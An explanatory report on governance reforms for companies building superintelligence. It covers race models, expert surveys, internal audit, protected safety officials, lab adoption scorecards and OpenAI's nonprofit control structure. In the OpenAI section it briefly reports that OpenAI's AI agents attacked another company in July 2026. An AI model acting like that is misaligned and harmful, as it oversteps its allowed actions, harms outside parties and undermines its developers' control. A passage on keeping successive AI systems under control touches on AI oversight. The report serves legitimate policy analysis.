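# Institutional reforms for organisations that are building superintelligence

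## Why a laboratory may neglect safety, and what a reform can change

Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A handful of companies say they intend to build it, and most concede that it could be dangerous. Institutional reforms change how such a company runs: who owns it, who sits on its board, how it spends its budget, which findings oblige it to stop, how it treats staff who object, and what outsiders may inspect. The case for these reforms is that a company's incentives can lead it to do too little about safety even when its people mean well.

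The word "superintelligence" is used more loosely than the definition suggests. Fortune (2025) called it vague while covering Meta's plans. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) says that artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches people at all tasks, while superintelligence goes far beyond them. Suleyman leads Microsoft's superintelligence team, which wants a "humanist" version that stays within limits and tends to focus on single domains such as medicine. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, has safe superintelligence as its only goal and product. In *Personal Superintelligence*, Meta promises the technology to everyone and expects it to raise "novel safety concerns". Meta's founder argues in a later letter, covered in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, that spreading superintelligence widely is itself a safeguard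 because it keeps power from concentrating.

OpenAI is a borderline case. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates its mission, which concerns AGI, but also warns against a small handful of companies controlling superintelligence. In September 2026, OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but has no terms on how fast they may go.

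Frontier developers, or laboratories, are companies that train the most capable models of their time. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

### What pulls against safety work

Safety research draws on the same inputs as a laboratory's other work. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, divides computing power into three uses: serving customers, training stronger models, and research that makes models less likely to cause harm. A chip can't do more than one of these jobs at once. Gan's scenario assumes that a racing laboratory puts half its computing power into stronger models and 5 percent into safety. Safety might get the smallest share because customers pay now and a stronger model attracts more of them, while the results of good safety research are mostly harms that didn't happen, which are harder to notice.

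Competition makes a laboratory more likely to neglect safety. Suleyman, writing from inside the industry, describes a "collective action problem" in which less safe models may develop faster and operate more freely. The disadvantage of being safer is usually called the *alignment tax*. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper, builds on this idea by treating testing as something that slows down whoever does it.

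Investors also put pressure on laboratories, because they expect a return and the return depends on products. Evidence of how this pressure affects conduct inside a company is limited. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured into a for-profit, but the new wording may not have changed its conduct. More direct evidence comes from 2024, when several prominent safety researchers left leading laboratories, some of them from OpenAI's Superalignment team. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* records their complaint that launch schedules were taking precedence over safety procedures. Safe Superintelligence advertises a business model that insulates safety from short-term commercial pressure, which suggests that laboratories do feel such pressure.

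Secrecy keeps outsiders from noticing when a laboratory neglects safety. Many of a laboratory's capabilities appear first in internal deployment, when the company uses a model for its own work, often before the public can use it. Rivals, regulators and the public see the model later or not at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy, and that secrecy makes it harder to hold a proper public debate about the risks.

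Finally, most of the harm from a serious accident would fall on people who have no say in the company. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, while everyone else can lose much more, and that loss does not appear in the company's accounts.

The companies can reply that if one laboratory slows down alone, a less careful one may take the lead. As Altman puts it, "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone." They can also argue that a catastrophe would destroy the company too, which should make its managers careful even without reform. For a simplified case, we can calculate exactly how careful they would be.

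### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins and builds its system. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's system is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

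Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the second-best team trails the best by Δ. The leader picks a safety level *s*. To overtake, the follower has to make up the gap of Δ by taking fewer precautions, so it needs a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Winning this way is worth just under *s* − Δ to the follower, because that is the chance that its system works. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*: the leader's system works with probability *s*, and the follower values that outcome at 1 − *e*. The follower therefore cuts its precautions and overtakes whenever

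*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which rearranges to *s* > Δ/*e*.

So the leader can afford a safety level of Δ/*e* and no more. (If Δ/*e* is 1 or above, it can afford total safety.)

If Δ = 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the race ends in disaster four times out of five. With *e* = 0.5 its safety is 0.4, and disaster follows three times out of five. The leader can't choose a higher level of safety in this milder race without being overtaken. If it chose 0.6, for example, the follower could win with safety just below 0.4, which would be worth almost 0.4 to it, while losing would be worth only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The leader has the best technology and would prefer to be safer, but how careful it is depends on how far ahead it is.

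Armstrong and colleagues also average over the possible gaps in capability between teams. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and *e* = 1, their formula gives a probability of disaster of two thirds for two teams and five sixths for five. They also find, surprisingly, that knowing how close the race is makes it more dangerous. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the probability for two teams drops to one half.

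### What the model leaves out

The model is a sketch, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest refinements, such as fuzzy information, enmities that differ between teams, and a race that unfolds over time. For judging reforms, though, its largest omission is the public. It counts a disaster only as a score of 0 for every team. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that this assumes a disaster hits all the firms equally.

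Each team in the model also has a single set of preferences, whereas a real laboratory has founders, directors, shareholders and staff who may want different things. A shareholder's stake may become worthless if a rival takes the whole market, just as it would after a catastrophe. Considering only that financial interest, the shareholder's *e* is close to 1. An employee who expects to go on living in the world after a rival wins probably has a much lower *e*. The laboratory's *s* therefore depends on which of them decides.

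Safety in the model is purely a brake, too. In Gan's model it accumulates: research done now lowers the danger at every later stage, so a month of delay buys something. Gan then asks how much a month must buy before anyone will accept it. The unit is cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. An industry acting together accepts another month if it cuts that total by *r*, the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent. A laboratory racing on its own holds out for

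*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of laboratories, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize. With three laboratories, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3 percent, or 33 times the industry's figure. Discounting accounts for 0.25 points of it. Another 0.5 arises because each laboratory counts the danger to its own future and ignores the danger to the other two. The remaining 7.5 is the contest for the prize. One should not lean on the 33, since Gan chose κ to make the laboratories spend half their computing power on stronger models. That the racing figure is the higher one doesn't depend on this choice. The public's losses are still missing, and including them would widen the gap between what a laboratory accepts and what society would want.

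The best support for the companies' reply comes from a model in which firms can watch each other and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance their capabilities, from 0 to a maximum of 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed slower speed *g*. Danger begins once the leading firm gets ahead of safety. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If a summary measure of the danger is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), restraint can't last, because either firm gains by breaking away. Above (1 − *g*)α, keeping pace with safety is stable but all-out racing is not. In between, the firms can settle into either pattern. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Self-interest can therefore be enough to restrain the firms if the danger is great enough and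 each can see what the other is doing.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that players race however large the catastrophe is, because the shared loss cancels out when each compares moving first with waiting. The disagreement is over whether one firm's restraint lowers the risk it faces. Holding back saves nobody if the rival will launch regardless, but it can save both firms if the rival may pause in response. Many proposed reforms are meant to make that response more likely.

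### Five things a reform can change

Some reforms change **who decides**, moving power from people with a high *e* to people with a lower one, or to people whose job is to take the public's losses into account. Fudenberg and Koh say that firms would find it easier to sustain restraint if they treated society's losses as their own. The mildest version is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. The directors decide how to weigh the two, so the outcome depends heavily on who appoints them. That is why OpenAI kept a nonprofit above its company and Anthropic gave trustees with no financial stake the power to elect most of its board.

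A reform can also leave the same people in charge and change **what they gain** by winning. In the worked example, halving *e* doubled the leader's safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging into joint projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* studies windfall clauses, in which a company pledges to give away part of any extraordinary profits from AI. Such a pledge makes coming second less bad. OpenAI's 2018 promise to assist a careful rival that neared AGI first, which index.vn quotes, followed the same logic. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggested that developers could form a mutual, an insurance company that its policyholders own, and police each other through it.

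**What resources safety gets** is the most concrete of the five, because one can count chips and staff. But laboratories can offset part of the benefit of extra safety resources by racing harder. Gan raises the safety share of computing power from 5 to 25 percent at every laboratory and finds that the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. It would fall further if the laboratories didn't respond to the extra safety by increasing the share of computing power they devote to research on stronger models from 50 to 75 percent.

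Other reforms settle in advance **what stops work**. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require new safeguards or a halt. A developer may then have to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the scenario that Gan borrows from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Both numbers are the scenario writers' judgments.

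In the race model, a stopping rule is a floor under *s*, and its effect depends heavily on whom it binds. Suppose only the leader commits to 0.8, with Δ = 0.2 and *e* = 1. The follower then wins with safety just under 0.6. That is far safer than the 0.2 of the open race, but the leader has given up its chance of success and gets nothing it values in return, so it has a strong incentive to abandon the commitment. A third team close behind the follower would also lower the winner's safety again. If the floor of 0.8 binds both teams, the follower can't undercut it, and the leader can raise its safety to almost 1 and still win. Gan also finds, in a different way, that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

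The last thing a reform can change is who outside the laboratory can see what goes on inside it, whether through evaluators working in the company, employees free to speak, or reports required by law. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information about capability adds danger, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, hidden capability makes restraint harder to sustain. The apparent conflict arises because Armstrong's teams choose once, so they can only use the information to trim their precautions to fit the gap in capability, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can catch a rival cheating and respond. At intermediate levels of danger, these firms' restraint survives only if the lag between building a model and deploying it stays under a certain length, since a longer lag lets a cheat build a bigger lead before anyone finds out. An inspector who sees models during internal deployment could shorten the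 time that cheating goes undetected. What the inspector passes on also matters. Checking how much computing power goes to safety, as Gan points out, doesn't make any capability finding public, so a laboratory can allow that check without showing its rivals how far ahead it is.

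## What experts have asked laboratories to do, and how much has been adopted

In the spring of 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, asked 92 experts from laboratories, universities and civil society which safety practices AGI laboratories should follow. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports the answers of the 51 who replied.

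### The 2023 survey

The survey listed 50 practices, each in the form "AGI labs should do X". Respondents had to rate 30 of them and could skip the other 20. They answered on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

A majority of the experts agreed with 49 of the 50 practices, and the average rating was 1.39. This table gives the five most popular practices, the five least popular, and some from the middle that matter for institutional reform.

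| Practice | Mean rating | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.90 | 98% |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 1.88 | 98% |
| Commission outside audits of models | 1.80 | 98% |
| Restrict how people can use powerful models | 1.80 | 98% |
| Hire outsiders to attack the model ("red teaming") | 1.76 | 98% |
| Pause development if dangerous capabilities appear | 1.61 | 92% |
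| Set up a risk committee of the board | 1.39 | 81% |
| Appoint a chief risk officer | 1.38 | 79% |
| Set up an internal audit team | 1.29 | 86% |
| Treat internal deployment like external deployment | 0.97 | 78% |
| Notify the government before deployment | 0.90 | 73% |
| Notify people whom the model will harm | 0.89 | 56% |
| Let rival laboratories scrutinise models | 0.72 | 59% |
| Avoid deploying models far ahead of existing ones | 0.64 | 57% |
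| Notify other laboratories before deployment | 0.44 | 42% |

The most popular practices are all checks or limits on a model around the time of its release. Most of the least popular ones would require a laboratory to tell somebody else what it is about to do.

About half the respondents worked at laboratories, and on average they supported the practices more than the academics did (1.54 against 1.16). But they rated some of the practices that would constrain management lower than everyone else did, giving pausing 1.36 against 1.91 and notifying the government 0.55 against 1.23. Neither difference is statistically significant, and with 50 items and so few respondents, chance alone would probably produce some gaps of this size.

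The survey covered a small group of safety specialists in 2023, so we can't infer from it what AI researchers in general believed, let alone the executives who would have had to pay for the practices. Schuett and colleagues chose the invitees and concede that they probably favoured people they knew. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, eleven worked at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and none at OpenAI.

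The statements also left out trade-offs. Respondents didn't have to say how long a laboratory should pause, or what it should give up to pay for an audit team. Schuett and colleagues suspect that this abstract wording raised agreement. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or little more than 20 seconds per statement even if they skipped all the optional ones.

Still, the survey makes it less likely that adoption was slow because the laboratories' own safety staff thought these practices were a bad idea. Participants at a workshop that accompanied the survey named competition as an obstacle, since laboratories might give up profit for safety only if their rivals did the same. Schuett and colleagues also found no public sign that any laboratory had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team.

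### Internal audit and the three lines of defence

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues for filling part of this gap. "Internal audit" here means a team that checks whether a company's risk management works and reports to the board of directors, independently of senior management.

The team is part of a scheme that companies call the Three Lines Model, formerly the three lines of defence. Suppose a laboratory wants to release a model that might help criminals break into computers.

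1. The first line is the people who build and sell the model. They own the risk, so it is their job to have the model tested and to add safeguards.
2. The second line is risk specialists, who help the first line and also challenge it. They might object that the tests were too easy.
3. The third line is internal audit. The auditors take no part in building or selling the model. They ask whether the laboratory's way of testing is any good and what happened to the second line's objections, and they take the answer to the board.

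Outside auditors and regulators can then check all three.

A third line mainly benefits the board, because without one, directors learn about risks mostly from the managers whose work they are supposed to judge. Auditors could also find safety practices that exist on paper but don't work, and hear concerns from staff.

Most listed companies use the model, and it is especially popular in finance. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. This is encouraging, but the association may exist because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. Fraud is also more familiar to auditors than a dangerous capability that nobody has thought to test for. Schuett accepts that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on the auditors' skill.

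*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses what the auditors should cover, how much technical information they need, who should employ them, and how often they should report. A laboratory can more easily trust auditors on its own staff with valuable secrets, but auditors from an outside firm depend less on the laboratory's goodwill.

### Safety officials who are hard to dismiss

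An auditor or safety official may hesitate to contradict a chief executive who can fire them. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposes borrowing a solution from American government. The president can't dismiss the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, merely for disagreeing with him. Their 14-year terms are staggered, so one president can't quickly replace them all, and the bank funds itself from interest on government securities. These protections make it harder for a president to stimulate the economy before an election.

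Caputo applies the idea to OpenAI as it stood in October 2024. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group. The group decided which cases to pass to the company's leadership and the board. The leadership chose what to do, and the board could overrule it.

OpenAI's board formally had the final say, but to check the chief executive it relied on information from an advisory group that the chief executive had picked. The chief executive only had to consult the board on appointments, membership rotated every year, and OpenAI's framework didn't protect members from removal. If the group decided that a warning from the Preparedness Team wasn't serious, it could recommend doing nothing.

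Caputo proposes that the board ratify appointments to both bodies and protect their members from removal. The company would also set aside money for both bodies that doesn't depend on its growth, so that an official who delays a lucrative release isn't cutting their own team's budget.

Caputo admits that this would slow decisions and use resources that could otherwise go into useful products. Caputo doesn't discuss the risk that a careless safety official would be as hard to remove as a careful one. The protection could also fail if the board that grants it is replaced. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, he returned within days and most of the directors lost their seats. Caputo concludes that laboratories need protected officials inside the company as well as at board level, and that governments would still have to regulate the laboratories.

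### High-reliability organisations

A third tradition starts from habits rather than from rules such as audit and job protection, which a company can follow without much care. It draws on high-reliability organisations, which do complex work where failure would be extremely damaging but very rarely fail. The usual examples are nuclear power stations, airports and nuclear aircraft carriers. Arnold (2023), in *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, points out that young sailors with six months of training run the carriers, which suggests that the reliability comes more from the organisation than from exceptional individuals.

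Such organisations typically treat near misses as warnings, rehearse emergencies, and let whoever knows most about a problem act on it, regardless of rank. Respondents to the 2023 survey wanted laboratories to adopt similar practices, such as reporting near misses as well as accidents (1.72), practising their emergency plans (1.65), and requiring at least two people for critical decisions (1.43).

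Arnold's main example of organisations acquiring these habits after they were founded is American health care, where some hospitals began to imitate the carriers in 2007. Genesis Health System, which serves five hospitals in Iowa, reported a large fall in serious safety events after about eight years of changes to its management and culture. This is weak evidence, because the hospitals were reporting on themselves, and Arnold says he doesn't know how they defined a serious event and isn't sure he believes the claims.

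If the claims are true, they are not very comforting for laboratories. Hospital staff can see when a patient has died, and they all want to prevent it, but a laboratory may get no clear sign that a model is dangerous until late, and its staff disagree about how large the danger is. Eight years is also a long time in AI. A nuclear operator can spend decades learning the faults of one type of reactor, whereas a laboratory's models change several times a year.

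Arnold thinks biology laboratories may be a closer comparison. A former laboratory worker told him that staff tend to do as little safety work as they can get away with, while leaders argue for the lowest risk category they can defend. This is only one person's account, but AI companies that define their own capability thresholds face the same temptation.

### Speeding up now and pausing later

These comparisons lead to Arnold's main argument, about a plan he attributes to OpenAI and, in a different form, to Anthropic. Under this plan, the laboratory builds a weak AI and uses it to work out how to align a stronger one, then repeats the process, keeping each system under control. If the next system looks too dangerous, the laboratory stops until it has a better method.

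Most debate about this plan is technical. Arnold grants for the sake of argument that the technical parts work, and asks whether a company could actually carry out the last step. His answer is that it probably couldn't unless the staff know the plan for stopping and accept it, for these reasons:

- Careful work is slow and annoying, so employees who don't believe in the danger will look for ways around the procedures.
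- The signs that it is time to stop are subtle, and people are bad at noticing things that would force them to abandon a major project.
- A pause leaves people without work. Managers must find them something else to do or risk their drifting back to making models stronger, and employees who fear for their jobs will press against the pause.
- Researchers who disagree can leave and continue the same work elsewhere.

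Arnold concludes that getting the organisation right must be among a laboratory's top three priorities. He expects a catastrophe if it is only among the top seven. He acknowledges that this ranking rests on his own experience of trying to change organisations, and that he may not be able to persuade someone with different experience.

The point about researchers leaving fits the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. In the milder of the two races worked out earlier, the leader could maintain a safety level of 0.4. If researchers left for the follower and halved the leader's lead, that safety level would fall to 0.2. An unpopular pause could therefore leave the laboratory less able to be careful afterwards than if it had never paused.

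OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the nearest thing to a real test. The board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he was reinstated. The dispute wasn't about pausing development, so it supports Arnold only indirectly. But it does show that a formal power may be of little use when employees don't accept the reasons for using it.

Other events count against the strongest version of the argument. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its new model Fable 5 within days of its release (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2026). A government order doesn't need the staff's agreement. But the plan requires telling hundreds of researchers to stop their research indefinitely, which is much harder than withdrawing a finished product.

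The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own. Arnold worried mainly that employees would defeat a pause, but these companies changed their pledges before employees had to carry them out, and some made them depend on what competitors do. A long pause in research probably requires staff who accept the plan for stopping, but their acceptance is not enough if the company itself rewrites the plan. An easy way to check the staff's side would be to ask engineers what finding would stop their project, who would decide, and what they would work on the next morning.

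### How much laboratories have adopted

Two scorecards measure adoption across companies. The earlier evidence comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight promises to the White House on subjects such as red teaming, security and public reporting. Wang and colleagues split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for proof in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 75.6 percent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

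The average company met 53.3 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Apple scored lowest, at 13.3. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because none of the other five companies met more than two of the three indicators, so the average can't exceed 20.8 percent.

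Some of the high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92.2 percent on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because companies that generate neither got full marks. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for giving their trust and safety teams real resources or authority, which is the indicator closest to institutional reform. The scores also can't show that the promises changed anything, since a company may have been doing the same things already.

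The newer scorecard is the July 2026 edition of the index, which covers nine companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026. It used public documents, press reports and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades within each of six domains, then averaged the domains to get an overall score out of 4.3.

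| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
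| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

The institute gives OpenAI an overall grade of C+ in its text but C in its table. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported a C. Meta rose from sixth place in the previous edition to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

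Existential safety, meaning readiness to control systems that match or exceed human abilities, is the weakest domain. The graders found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three companies. Those companies did better than the rest mainly because they publish relevant research and support outside researchers. One grader objected to relying on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, because detecting a problem doesn't prevent it. In 2023, about 90 percent of the experts who rated the idea wanted laboratories to publish an alignment strategy, and none opposed it.

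The grades suggest that laboratories adopted the practices on the 2023 list that don't limit management's power. The leading three now run documented tests for dangerous capabilities and work with external testers, as nearly all the experts had asked. But almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety tests. Internal deployment, which the experts had ranked near the bottom of the list, has become a serious gap. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after broad use inside the company.

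Laboratories have adopted less of what experts proposed on organisational design. Google DeepMind's framework contains no internal or external audit mechanism, and the graders couldn't tell who at the company could halt a deployment against executives' wishes. OpenAI's leadership can still override the Safety Advisory Group, a weakness that Caputo described from a different angle in 2024. Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment, and xAI's names no decision-maker. Anthropic has gone furthest, designating an officer for its framework and committing to outside review.

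### What public documents miss, and what the companies reply

Both scorecards rely heavily on what companies choose to publish. A laboratory may score zero for excellent security because it keeps the details secret, while good written policies may earn a high score even if security is poor. The Future of Life Institute says that it can't verify companies' claims independently and may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to observe. Arnold thinks culture decides the outcome, and the published frameworks don't show whether engineers would follow them.

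Another problem with the index is that some of its indicators measure agreement with the people who run it. A company gets credit for answering the institute's questionnaire and for endorsing a 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A laboratory that thinks superintelligence should be built sooner will do worse on the second indicator. The index is also not fully independent of the 2023 survey, since two of its seven graders, Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, answered that survey. These problems don't account for the findings about missing audits and unclear authority, which anyone can check against the companies' frameworks.

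Companies can fairly reply to their low security scores that publishing how they guard model weights may help a thief, and that only one of the eight White House promises was to report publicly. Wang and colleagues accept both points, but note that at least one company had disclosed enough to meet each of the security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger. When *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories in 2024 what they had done, six answered. The magazine found real progress on red teaming and on marking AI-generated content, but less on sharing information.

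The companies defend their weakened pledges with the familiar argument against slowing down alone, and several frameworks now let a company relax its safeguards if competitors don't apply similar ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive each said in 2026 that they would support a slowdown or pause that also bound their rivals. The index's graders answer that standards will fall everywhere if every laboratory waits for the others, and they want pledges that hold whatever competitors do. The Future of Life Institute adds that the companies' proposals don't specify what would trigger a joint pause, what would end it, or who would judge.

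## OpenAI: a nonprofit board with power over a company

OpenAI is a company controlled by a charity. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can stop the company from releasing a model. This arrangement is meant to give the final decision on safety to people who don't profit from a release. OpenAI has tried two versions of it and had a crisis under each. The board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive under the first version, in November 2023, and OpenAI's own AI agents attacked another company under the second, in July 2026.

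### The nonprofit and its capped-profit arm

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In its filings in 2016 and 2017, it described its work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (Fortune, 2026). Larger models soon cost more than donors would pay, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that could take investors' money.

The new arm capped investors' returns, and any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge of management, and the mission came before profit in every decision. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition of critics, adds that OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the board could still decide not to sell AGI.

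### What happened in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive and a fellow director. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and explained little more. They didn't need anyone's permission, and no investor could overrule them. Even Microsoft, which had invested billions, had no seat on the board.

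Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. The company depended on its employees, and more than 700 of roughly 770 signed a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman was back within days, and of the four directors who had voted to remove him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat.

The board controlled a legal entity that owned the contracts, the code and the trained models. It did not control the researchers, and the computers came from Microsoft. Once the staff had signed the letter, the directors had to choose between a company run by Altman and a company with almost no employees. If the employees left, the research would probably have continued at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no say. The directors could therefore have lost most of their influence over the technology by using their full legal power. Many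 employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

The episode is weaker evidence about safety decisions, since the directors never pointed to a specific danger. Dismissing a popular chief executive is also about the most drastic thing a board can do, whereas delaying one release by a month threatens nobody's job. A board that can take small steps and explain them may have more usable power than one whose only strong option is dismissal.

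### What the attorneys general won

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business. The nonprofit would pursue charitable projects in health care, education and science, and would have no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder.

The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, supervise charities and could have objected. After nearly a year of negotiation, they let a revised plan go ahead in October 2025 in return for 20 concessions. This table draws on Not For Private Gain's comparison to show what changed.

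| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What does the nonprofit control? | Management | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Appointment of directors; approval of safety and security decisions |
| Does it govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it get profits above a cap? | Yes | No | No |
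| How much equity does it hold? | About 2% | About 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares later |

In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI calls the outcome "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today" and argues that the company's mission and its commercial success now advance together. Critics consider it much better than the 2024 proposal but much weaker than the control the nonprofit had before. Both could be right, since OpenAI is comparing itself with other laboratories, few of which have ever given a charity any control.

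### How the control works now

The agreement that the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed with OpenAI is public, and Delaware's terms match it on nearly every point. As long as the Foundation holds a special class of shares called Class N, it alone appoints the company's directors. It can also remove them, but the California agreement uses the word "sole" only for appointments. According to Not For Private Gain, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. However, Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that Delaware's attorney general had announced that only the Foundation can remove directors.

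That vote would be hard to win. If the Foundation's 26 percent stake counts in the vote and the Foundation votes no, holders of about 90 percent of the other shares would have to agree to reach two thirds of the total. This requirement falls as OpenAI sells new shares, because the Foundation's stake shrinks. The coalition's later report, Not For Private Gain (2026), estimates that a funding round in March 2026 may have reduced the stake to 22.3 percent, which would lower the requirement to about 86 percent.

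When deciding on safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, rather than balancing it against shareholders' returns as usual. This duty is much stronger than the usual one, but it is hard to enforce because it concerns a director's reasons. A director who wants to release a risky model can usually argue that the release serves the mission, for example because the revenue funds safety research or because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, told Fortune that boards will be hard to hold to account for safety when neither the nonprofit's mission nor the company's mentions it. The directors' duty partly addresses his concern because it explicitly covers safety and security.

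The Foundation can act on a particular model through the Safety and Security Committee. Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model that has passed its tests for dangerous capabilities, but the committee still has doubts.

1. The committee's chair can learn of the plan early, because he may attend all meetings of the company's board and must receive the safety information that the board receives.
2. The committee can ask for more evidence or require extra safeguards.
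3. If it remains unsatisfied, it can halt the release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
4. The company's directors can't answer by pointing to lost revenue, since on this question they may consider only the mission. A contract also gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
5. If OpenAI broke the agreement, the attorney general could take the dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court.

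In 2023 the directors had no outside support against the staff and Microsoft. Today, a committee that halts a release can cite a legal duty, and the state can intervene if directors neglect that duty for commercial reasons. But researchers can still leave, and no agreement with a state could prevent that.

Several of the other concessions are meant to keep this power alive:

- The company must give the Foundation the staff and other resources that it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about how much that is, the Foundation's board decides.
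- Within a year, a second director besides the committee's chair must serve only on the Foundation's board.
- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
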